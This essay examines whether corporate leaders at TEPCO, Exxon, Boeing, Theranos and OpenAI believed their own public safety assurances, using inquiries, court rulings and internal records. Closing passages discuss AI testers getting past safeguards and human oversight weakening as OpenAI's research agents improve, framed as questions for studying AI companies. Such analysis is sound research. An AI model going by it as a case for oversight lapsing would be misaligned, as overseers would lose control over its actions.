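Officials were already criticising the "safety myth" a decade before Fukushima. After an accident at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission addressed the myth in its white paper for 2000. The commission said many people in the industry did not actually think nuclear power was absolutely safe, and asked how the myth had arisen anyway. Its explanations included too much faith in the plants' design and safety record, and the search for simple messages that would win over communities near proposed plants.

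### Why an improvement looked like a confession

Suppose a utility has told a town that its plant is safe, and then builds a higher sea wall. People will ask whether the plant was unsafe before. If the utility says yes, it admits that it misled them, and if it says no, it has to explain why it spent money on the wall.

In 2010 Niigata prefecture, which has a large TEPCO plant, planned an evacuation drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national regulator advised that this would make residents needlessly anxious, and the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead, as Yoichi Funabashi and Kay Kitazawa recounted in *Fukushima in Review* (2012).

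TEPCO (2012) conceded in slides for outside advisers that similar fears had affected its decisions. Staff worried that admitting the need for new measures against severe accidents would hurt the company in court, alarm local people and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. They also feared that the plants would have to shut down until the measures were ready, and that publishing studies of tsunami risk would force an immediate shutdown.

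The following year, the task force added that the utilities' federation had strongly opposed making such measures compulsory. One reason was a lawsuit seeking to cancel the permit for another company's plant at Ikata. TEPCO finished a set of voluntary measures in 2002, including vents and links between the reactors' power supplies, and then largely stopped.

Even a manager who judges the danger accurately can fall into this trap. Suppose, with invented figures, that he puts the chance of a disastrous flood at 1 in 1,000 a year and its cost to the company at 10 trillion yen. The expected loss over ten years is about 100 billion yen, and watertight doors costing 1 billion would prevent it. If the company has always been open about flood risk, fitting the doors might carry a 2 percent chance of a shutdown costing 500 billion. The expected cost of fitting them is 11 billion, so he fits them.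 If the company has promised absolute safety, fitting the doors looks like an admission that the plant isn't absolutely safe, and the chance of a shutdown might be 30 percent. The expected cost rises to 151 billion, which is more than the expected loss from a flood. A manager who cares only about the company's money then leaves the doors off, even though his estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

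He would also have good reason to stop thinking about that estimate. TEPCO's diagram of what went wrong includes a "desire to believe that safety was adequate", so people who can't contradict an assurance may eventually come to believe it.

TEPCO's admissions are somewhat credible because they could hurt the company in court. But the task force reconstructed motives after the disaster, and a company may find it easier to admit to a general fear of public opinion than to blame particular executives. The task force also listed more ordinary causes, such as cost, overwork and weak technical skills.

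Cost does not fully explain why TEPCO did not make its battery rooms watertight. The task force wrote that dealing with cracks in the steel shroud around a reactor core could cost tens of billions of yen but did nothing for safety. TEPCO paid for such work because the cracks could keep a reactor shut. Watertight rooms would have helped in a flood but would not have produced more electricity.

### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

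The first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground 10 metres above the local reference sea level, and the emergency seawater pumps were at 4 metres. Over the years, TEPCO raised its estimate of the highest tsunami it should plan for.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height above the reference level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest tsunami on record at a nearby port, from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
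| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 m |
| February 2008 | Rough estimate that allowed for a large earthquake off Fukushima | 7.7 m or more |
| Later in 2008 | Detailed calculation on the same assumption | 15.7 m |

TEPCO raised pumps and waterproofed buildings after the 2002 estimate. But the engineers' method did not include any large tsunami starting in the deep trench off Fukushima, because nobody had a record of one. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

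The records covered only about 400 years. A record that short has a two in three chance of missing an event that happens once in 1,000 years on average. Yet according to TEPCO's task force, engineers designing nuclear plants could generally ignore only events rarer than once in a million years.

There were also reasons to doubt the forecast. According to the Tokyo High Court, the government's disaster planners would have preferred not to publish it, and the research headquarters later graded it C on a scale from A to D for both the location and the probability of such an earthquake. But when the Society of Civil Engineers surveyed experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that these tsunamis could start anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that none would start off Fukushima.

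In 2006 a trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what waves above the design height would do to one reactor and how to limit the damage. The task force later thought some of these ideas would have been useful, but the company did not seriously consider them at the time because it trusted the existing method.

### Who saw the figure

In February 2008 TEPCO's senior executives attended a meeting that staff nicknamed the *gozen kaigi*, a term for a council held before the emperor. The slides included the tsunami estimate of 7.7 metres or more, but the minutes record no discussion of tsunamis and no instructions. The executives later denied that anyone had explained the tsunami slides to them, which the High Court did not accept. The court also rejected a statement by the manager who had presented the slides. He had told prosecutors that the executives approved his plan, but he was a suspect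 at the time and may have wanted to share the blame.

On 10 June 2008 the company's civil engineers showed the 15.7-metre figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They calculated that the sea could flood the ground around the first four reactors up to 5.7 metres deep. A wall would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out on its own. The figure astonished Muto and the staff from other departments, which suggests they had sincerely thought the existing defences were about right.

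The engineers wanted approval to start on countermeasures. Their main argument was that experts behind the 2002 forecast would be on the panel reviewing the plant's safety, so TEPCO could not ignore the forecast and expect to pass. They did not argue that the wave was likely, and they conceded that the forecast gave no clear grounds for its conclusion. One chart, based on a method still under development, put the chance of a tsunami reaching the higher ground at reactor 6 at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million a year. In their slides, the engineers also mentioned a "risk" in showing the results to outside experts, and asked how the company should present them, since it could not finish any construction before its report to the regulator was due.

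Muto questioned the reliability of the calculation. He asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment, but did not decide whether to build defences against the higher wave. That summer TEPCO estimated that a barrier would cost tens of billions of yen and concluded that it could not verify the calculation. In June 2009 it asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter. TEPCO did not tell the public, although an employee whose job was to represent the local community's view had been at the June 2008 meeting. In August 2010, seven months before the accident, TEPCO formed a working group on tsunami measures at the urging of a staff member who feared more delay.

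A manager might have asked for another study because he doubted the figure or because he wanted to put off an admission. But if he had only wanted better science, he could have made the battery rooms watertight while he waited. According to the engineers' slides, Japan Atomic Power and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency were already planning measures based on the 2002 forecast, so at least two other nuclear operators had found it possible to prepare.

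### What the inquiries concluded

The harshest report came in July 2012 from NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes its verdict that those responsible had "effectively betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. It also concluded that TEPCO had fought new safety rules because they would disrupt its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. On this account, the industry knew enough about the danger to want to avoid discussing it.

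The government's investigation committee reported later that month and put more weight on belief. It said utilities and officials had failed to see the danger as real because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety" (quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*). Yukiya Amano, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the agency's report in 2015 and similarly blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. He wrote that operators had accepted the assumption and that neither the regulators nor the government had challenged it.

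The three inquiries agree on most of what people did but differ on why. Someone who sincerely believed accidents were impossible could lobby against a safety rule because they saw it as a waste of money. Failing to prepare for an accident doesn't prove sincere belief either, since people with doubts might have avoided preparing if it would have looked like admitting the danger. TEPCO's task force blamed both the assumption that the plants were already safe and the fear of saying otherwise. That explanation is probably right, though the task force did not establish which executives had which motive.

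### What the executives could have foreseen

Courts had better access to individuals' knowledge, because they could question witnesses and obtain internal documents. Their decisions have conflicted.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Acquitted three executives of criminal negligence |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Cleared the state of liability to evacuees |
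| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Ordered four executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholders' lawsuit |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Made the acquittals of two executives final; the third had died |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award |
| September 2026 | Osaka District Court | Ordered TEPCO to compensate some evacuees and cleared the state |

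CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, from a group opposed to nuclear power, follows these cases up to 2025.

The main dispute was over the 2002 forecast. The judges in the shareholders' case found it reliable enough to oblige the executives to act, and wrote that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In the criminal case, the Supreme Court disagreed about the forecast and held that the executives could not have predicted a tsunami as large as the one that struck, Newsday reported. The earthquake that caused that tsunami released about 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the forecast.

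In the 2025 appeal, the High Court said that TEPCO should have respected the forecast but had no clear legal duty to act on it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reported that the court also found that the executives' data had not given them a sense of urgency. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

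The latest judgment, from Osaka, was about compensation and did not revisit what the executives could have foreseen. 张 (2026) reported in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* that the court cleared the state because even proper regulation would probably not have prevented the accident.

The High Court asked whether the tsunami was foreseeable enough to create a legal duty, after weighing the harm from an accident against the company's duty to supply electricity. An executive could have had serious private doubts and still won on that test, because the courts were not deciding whether the executives believed the safety myth. The finding about urgency is the closest to a finding about belief, but a person may lack urgency because he thinks a risk is small or because he avoids examining it.

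### Telling commitment from belief

The best evidence that TEPCO's managers believed the claim of absolute safety is an internal document. In November 2010 the nuclear division's risk committee listed the risks connected with a severe accident beyond the plant's design. The list included new regulations, demands for costly equipment and a revived lawsuit over the plant's permit, but not the accident itself. A company-wide committee accepted this in February 2011, a month before the tsunami. Managers who privately expected a meltdown would probably have planned for one in internal documents, unless they feared that a court would obtain the documents.

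The contrast between old and new plants suggests commitment. TEPCO separated emergency generators better at its newer plants, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but did not make the same change at the older Fukushima Daiichi. A company can present a safer new plant as progress, but making the same change at an old plant suggests that the old plant was unsafe. The task force's simpler explanation, that staff thought the change would be enormously expensive, may be enough.

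Falsified data would be stronger evidence that a utility doesn't believe its own safety claims. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the president and the chairperson of Chubu Electric, another Japanese utility, said in September 2026 that they would resign over manipulated earthquake data for two reactors. People who knowingly change safety data must expect the true figures to cause trouble, but they might still think the reactors are safe and the rules too strict.

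A more direct test would remove the penalty for admitting a problem. If a law prevented courts from treating a safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, managers who had held back for fear of lawsuits should start making improvements, while those who thought their plants were already safe should carry on as before. Managers' private estimates of the risk from before and after the law would help show whether their beliefs had also changed.

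Researchers could compare the safeguards on an AI company's new model with those on its older models still in use. If the company finds a weakness in both but fixes only the new model, it may be trying to avoid admitting a problem with the old one. Cost would be a less convincing excuse than it was at Fukushima if the fix were a cheap software change. A company that has already warned that its safeguards might fail should find it easier to fix the old model too, because doing so would not contradict its earlier statements.

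## Exxon, Boeing and Theranos: private records against public assurances

TEPCO's task force had to infer what managers had believed partly from what they were willing to say after the disaster. For Exxon, Boeing and Theranos, lawsuits and official investigations uncovered what people had told each other at the time. These records show much about what scientists, pilots and laboratory staff thought. The leaders' beliefs are less clear, and those of Theranos's founder are the hardest to establish.

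### Exxon's forecasts

Scientists at Exxon (ExxonMobil since 1999) warned executives from at least 1977 that burning fossil fuels could heat the planet dangerously. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company scientists' forecasts were. They found 16 projections of future temperature in 32 internal documents and 72 published papers. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, and the other four came from outside research.

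The simplest check was to compare the projected warming per decade with the warming later measured. But a good climate model can fail this test if people burn more or less fuel than its users assumed, so Supran and colleagues also compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. For carbon dioxide, forcing in watts per square metre is about 5.35 × ln(C′/C), where C is the starting concentration and C′ the later one. A doubling gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7, and multiplying this by a model's warming per unit of forcing gives the warming the model implies for that doubling.

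A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the 95 percent margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first check and 12 passed the second. When projections from the same graph are counted as one, 10 of 12 passed the first check and 9 of 12 passed the second. Across all four counts, the success rate ranged from 63 to 83 percent.

Vague forecasts pass such checks more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's typical error to the error from predicting no warming. If a model projects warming of 0.20°C a decade and the world warms by 0.18°C, the forecast's skill is roughly 1 − 0.02/0.18, or 89 percent.

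| Forecasts | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 that Exxon's scientists reported | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from the company's own models | 72% | 75% |
| 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |
| Three that NASA's James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 | 38–66% | 28–81% |

Exxon's scientists were therefore about as good as anyone at forecasting global warming, but the company said publicly that nobody could do it. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and Lee Raymond, the chief executive, called projections "sheer speculation" in 1999. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to tell how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although an Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference in warming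 at 1.3°C.

The company replies that its scientists were only keeping pace with their field. A spokesman told Scientific American that their research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 publicly available, peer-reviewed ones. This fairly answers the charge that Exxon hid its science, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, but it does not explain why the company's advertisements contradicted those papers. Supran and Oreskes's *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'* describes paid articles in The New York Times from 1989 to 2004 that overwhelmingly expressed doubt about climate change, while the company's reports and papers mostly did not.

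Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. Both have given expert help in lawsuits against the industry, and a charity that finances such lawsuits partly funded the 2023 study. But anyone can check Exxon's forecasts against the temperature record.

ExxonMobil also cites its victory in a 2019 trial in New York, where the judge praised its "culture of disciplined analysis". According to Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023), he also wrote that the trial was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". He ruled on whether the company had misled investors about its finances, so his decision does little to establish what its executives thought about the climate.

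### Did Exxon's executives believe their scientists?

The campaign slogan "Exxon knew" attributes knowledge to the whole company. Its scientists knew about climate change and told management, but that doesn't show that management believed them.

Frank Sprow, who ran corporate research, told Matthews and Eaton (2023), in *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change*, that he and Raymond had accepted that the climate was changing but questioned how far humans were responsible and how serious it would be. He said this decades later, when this was a convenient account to give. Steve Coll, who wrote a book about the company, is a more independent source. He told Harper's, in *Private Empire* (2012), that Raymond had a "personal conviction" that the science was wrong. Raymond had a doctorate in chemical engineering. In a 2005 television appearance, he blamed sunspots for climate change and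 reminded viewers, "Look, I am a scientist," according to USC Dornsife. His training may have made him more willing to trust his own judgement over that of his climate modellers.

Even if Raymond was sincere, it is unclear where his doubt came from. In 1988 Sprow had written that an international agreement to act on warming could badly hurt Exxon, and that further research should "Protect the value of our resources". He said the company adopted this as policy and stopped most of its internal climate research, paying universities and other organisations to do it instead. Executives with a strong financial reason to doubt the science therefore left themselves with fewer in-house scientists who could correct them. This would produce motivated reasoning even in someone who never gave a speech. To attribute Raymond's doubt to his speeches, we would need to know what he thought before he started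 giving them.

Under Tillerson, Exxon accepted more of climate science in public than he did in private. In 2006 the company acknowledged that greenhouse gases posed risks that might "prove significant". But in summaries of internal documents that Matthews and Eaton obtained, Tillerson dismissed the worst-case scenario of the UN's climate panel as "not credible" and called the goal of limiting warming to 2°C "something magical". He had the words "weather extremes and storms" removed from a draft disclosure because he thought they would give the idea too much credibility. In 2015 he asked his scientists how well climate models handled volcanoes and forest fires. That question is some evidence that his doubts were sincere, although he may have wanted material for his next speech.

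So the denial may have been more sincere than the later acceptance. People who accuse AI companies of doom marketing similarly suspect that the companies sound more worried in public than they are in private.

Exxon's business decisions fit the scientists' views better than the executives'. In 1980 it paid $400 million for rights to the Natuna gas field in the South China Sea, then left the field undeveloped after finding that production would make it the world's largest single source of carbon dioxide. The company also strengthened its Arctic installations against rising seas and thawing ground. Critics at the Rockefeller Family Fund, writing in The New York Review of Books, take this as proof that Exxon always accepted the science when its own money was at stake. Natuna is weaker evidence for this than the Arctic work, because Exxon could have been planning for regulation without believing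 in the danger behind it. The employee who wrote an internal report on the field said the company was unsure when governments would restrict emissions. The engineers who ordered the Arctic work, however, may not have shared Raymond's views.

Roger Cohen, one of the scientists, later changed his mind. In 1982 he wrote to a colleague that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged" on the effects of carbon dioxide, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*. He retired in 2003 as a manager of strategic planning and became an outspoken sceptic. Inside Climate News' *Roger Cohen* reports that he wrote in 2008 that he had retired convinced by the case for human-caused warming, then studied the details and found it "flimsy". By his account, he did not accept the company's message while he worked there and adopted something like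 it after he left. Pressure to conform does not explain this well. He may have absorbed the doubts slowly, or picked them up from friends or politics in retirement.

Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reported in October that the Massachusetts attorney general had filed previously undisclosed documents on ExxonMobil's internal deliberations. The US Supreme Court is also considering a case that could decide whether more than two dozen similar lawsuits go ahead (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026).

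### Boeing's messages

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had promised customers that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per plane if regulators required that training.

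In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 pages of internal messages. One employee wrote that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Another wrote in 2018 that God had still not forgiven him for "the covering up I did last year". In an earlier email, Mark Forkner, the plane's chief technical pilot, joked about "jedi-mind tricking" other regulators into accepting the training he had persuaded America's Federal Aviation Administration to approve.

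The Boeing employees who wrote these messages did not believe everything the company was telling regulators. But many of their harshest messages were about the simulators, which kept failing tests, rather than about MCAS. One employee asked another whether he would put his family on a MAX whose pilots had trained in those simulators, and both said they would not. Neither was predicting the problem with MCAS that would bring down two planes. The messages are also a small and unrepresentative sample from a huge company, since staff who were satisfied with the plane had little reason to write about it.

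Forkner had once believed what he told the FAA. In November 2016 he found in a simulator that MCAS operated at much lower speeds than he had thought, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors accused him of fraud for keeping quiet about it afterwards. His lawyers argued that the simulator had been malfunctioning, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

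*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed engineers' mistaken assumptions as well as managers' lack of openness. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

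Senior managers seem to have known less than their staff. Michael Teal, the chief engineer on the MAX, told congressional investigators that when he approved changes to MCAS, he had not known it relied on a single sensor. Even after both crashes, Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the programme, rejected the suggestion that its development had been a failure. Both men had an interest in giving these answers, but Leverkuhn's was so damaging to his reputation that he probably meant it.

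Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, is harder to judge. After the first crash, Boeing concluded in an internal review that MCAS was a safety issue and began to redesign it. The company then assured the public, in a statement Muilenburg had approved, that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused him and Boeing of misleading investors. Muilenburg paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the accusation.

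Muilenburg may have known about the fault and still thought the plane safe enough to fly until the new software was ready. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. Someone who expected a fix within months could have thought a second crash before then was unlikely. The second crash cost Boeing billions of dollars and led to Muilenburg's firing, so he would have had strong reason to ground the planes if he had expected it. Whether or not he believed the plane was safe, the public statement was misleading because it left out the reason for worry.

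### Theranos and the founder's belief

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. In separate trials, juries convicted her and Sunny Balwani, the company's president, of fraud. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Holmes*, upheld both convictions. Her amended opinion, reprinted in an *Appendix* (2026) filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, describes how far the pair's statements to investors departed from the facts.

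| Subject | Evidence at the trials | What investors were led to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | Theranos's Edison machine ran only 12 kinds of test; the laboratory ran others on machines from other manufacturers | Theranos used only its own machines |
| Money | No revenue in 2012 or 2013 | $200 million in revenue from the Defense Department |
| The military | The armed forces never used the Edison on the battlefield | Troops were using it there |
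| Drug companies | Pfizer and others had not validated the technology | They had, according to reports to which Holmes had added their logos |

Laboratory staff had told Holmes and Balwani about the Edison's problems as they happened. Before testing patients' blood, staff checked each machine by running a sample with a known value. Erika Cheung, who had joined straight from college, testified that about one check in four failed. Mark Pandori, a laboratory director, found large differences between an Edison's results and those of a conventional machine on the same tests.

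In 2016 Holmes hired another laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond to federal inspectors who had found "immediate jeopardy" to patients. He told her that the Edisons had apparently never worked properly. Holmes replied that the laboratory's controls were at fault, not the device. She might have been lying to protect herself, or she might have believed it, because any bad result can be blamed on the people who ran the test.

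Testifying in her own defence in late 2021, Holmes said she had believed in the technology and relied on her scientists and on early studies with drug companies. She admitted adding the logos and said she regretted it. She also said she had never sold a share, even when her stake was worth billions on paper. Like the securitisers' house purchases, this is some evidence of sincerity, though selling would have alarmed the investors she needed.

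The jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them. It acquitted her of four charges involving patients and could not agree on three involving earlier investors. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the jurors must have concluded that she didn't believe everything she told the three investors. They didn't have to decide whether she believed the machine would eventually work, but one of them, Wayne Kaatz, told ABC News afterwards, "She still believes in it, and we still believe she believes in it."

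Holmes's acquittals on the charges involving patients do not prove that she thought their results were accurate. Her jury may have decided only that she was too far removed from the patients to be guilty of defrauding them. A separate jury convicted Balwani, who ran the laboratory, on all 12 counts, including those involving patients.

The appeals court did not settle the matter either, because it was reviewing how the judge in both trials had handled evidence, sentences and compensation. It agreed that the inspectors' findings were relevant to Holmes's state of mind. It also held that some of the laboratory directors' testimony was expert opinion that should have gone through stricter checks, but that the error had made no difference. This was partly because the government had also shown that Holmes lied about money, the military and the drug companies, and none of that depended on whether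 the machine worked.

Holmes could therefore have believed in her invention while committing fraud. Former employees described demonstrations in which an Edison ran a fake programme in front of important visitors while staff secretly tested some of the visitors' blood on other companies' machines. Anyone who arranged this knew the Edison was not ready, but may have been sure it soon would be. An AI executive could make a similar mistake about safeguards by describing what she expects them to do in a year as though they already did it.

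### When everyone praises the boss

People had also told Holmes for years that she was a genius. She had appeared on magazine covers, and retired generals and statesmen sat on her board. Management researchers have asked whether this kind of attention changes what chief executives believe.

Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock set out the theory in *Believing One's Own Press* (2004). They argue that journalists want a person to write about, so they credit a company's success to its chief executive and play down luck, colleagues and market conditions. If the executive accepts this explanation, she becomes overconfident and keeps doing what made her famous, even after conditions change. The paper presents no data of its own. The best earlier evidence is a 1997 study of 106 large takeovers, in which Hayward and Donald Hambrick found that chief executives who had recently received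 more praise in the press paid higher premiums for the companies they bought. Those executives may have been bolder to begin with, which could explain both the praise and the premiums.

Flattery from colleagues may matter more than magazine covers, because colleagues have seen the accounts. In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed several hundred American chief executives, along with managers and directors who worked with them, about how often colleagues complimented the chief executive or pretended to agree with him. Chief executives who were flattered more often rated their own judgement and leadership more highly. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change strategy and eventually more likely to lose their jobs.

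This evidence is closer to what happens in an office than any laboratory experiment on self-persuasion, but nobody assigned the flattery at random. Vain executives may hire flatterers, or reward agreement until everyone learns to agree. The evidence also implies a different mechanism from self-persuasion, in which the chief executive makes a claim, his staff repeat it to him, and he mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation. He would risk believing his own claims even if he rarely spoke in public, and a blunt deputy might protect him better than a smaller communications budget.

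### Why some doubts survived

The people whose private views stayed furthest from the company's message had usually seen the test results themselves. Cheung watched the Edison fail, Boeing's staff worked with faulty simulators, and Exxon's modellers did the calculations. Raymond, Teal and Holmes relied on others to report such results, often in summary, so they could more easily explain them away or never hear about them. Some of this difference could be due to selection, since careful people may prefer working in a laboratory to running a company.

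Quick feedback also helped, because a blood-test machine gives a wrong answer within hours, whereas Exxon's forecasts took decades to confirm. Until then, an executive could call them speculation without any single event proving him wrong. Cohen would have found it much harder to sustain his change of mind about a machine that failed one check in four.

Distance from the audience is a less convincing explanation. Exxon's modellers and Cheung may have kept their doubts more easily because they did not have to sell anything to investors or the public, but Forkner dealt with regulators constantly and still mocked them. In the saying-is-believing experiments, people's memories shifted towards their own messages mainly when they respected the audience's judgement. Someone who thinks he is fooling a regulator has no such respect, so Forkner's contempt may have protected his private view as effectively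 as distance would have.

A tester at an AI company who gets past a safeguard knows within minutes that it has failed, and a press release is unlikely to persuade her otherwise. Her estimate of the chance that the same model will contribute to a catastrophe is more like an Exxon forecast because it takes much longer to check, but in her case the result may come too late to correct anyone. The company's messaging is therefore much more likely to influence her opinion of the overall risk than her opinion of a particular safeguard.

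## OpenAI: what staff believe about the company's safety mission

OpenAI's leaders have said publicly for years that AI could cause human extinction, but a researcher who works there thinks most of his colleagues don't treat that as a serious possibility. If he is right, OpenAI's staff are less worried than its public statements suggest. This is the opposite of Exxon, where scientists took climate change more seriously than the company did in its advertisements.

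### What OpenAI has told the public

OpenAI's warnings about AI were mild at first. When it announced its founding as a nonprofit, OpenAI (2015) wrote only that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly". The founders were firmer in saying that it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day. In that copy, the founders wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

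In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that developers might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also said that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocating good policy would not be enough. But it limited this comparative claim by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented this promise and a cap on investors' returns as ways of keeping the company's incentives in line with a good outcome, which is an adequacy claim about how OpenAI is run rather than about its technology.

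OpenAI's starkest warning came in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and might lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system, which is close to the opposite of claiming that its safety measures were adequate. It promised to look for a way within four years, using a new team and 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far.

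By 2025 OpenAI was putting more weight on adequacy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which made it sensible to treat even weak systems with great caution. The company now expected gradual progress, in which each release teaches developers how to make the next system safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new reasoning favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

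OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and later used it as an example of its old caution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called that worry "misplaced" in retrospect and said it had led to the company's policy of gradual release. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, so OpenAI may simply have learned from the evidence. But the lack of much damage from one weak model is almost no evidence about the safety of a much stronger one, just as 24 safe flights were little evidence that the Shuttle was safe.

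Altman's principles, published in April 2026, also changed how OpenAI compared itself with other developers. He contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people everywhere share it, and put OpenAI on the side of sharing. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles no longer included the promise to stop competing. Altman instead expected "periods" when OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what would trigger them.

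OpenAI has continued to warn that AI is dangerous. In November 2025 it called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said nobody should deploy one without being able to control it, according to Capacity. In mid-2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. By September Altman had backed a slowdown and ruled out selling shares to the public that year, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Postponing a share sale can be costly, but a company may have reasons other than safety to do it.

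That month OpenAI also told the public that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", even though AI agents were doing more of its research. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. People were therefore in charge partly because the agents could not yet work without help, and this safeguard will weaken as the agents improve.

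Critics have made too much of another change, the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026) highlighted it in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. According to Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, OpenAI removed the word in 2024, when it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But that sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter.

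### A fifth of the computing power

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to its superalignment team. This promise is the easiest part of the company's safety message to check, because computing power is expensive and a company that fears a disaster should be willing to pay to prevent it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said that the team never got close to 20 percent. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members by the end, less than a year after announcing it.

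The promise was so vague that OpenAI may not have broken it. It covered only the computing power secured by July 2023 and allowed four years to use it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect an equal share each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not to a single team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. None of this explains the refusals, though. The team wanted the chips for its more ambitious experiments, and managers decided other work had priority.

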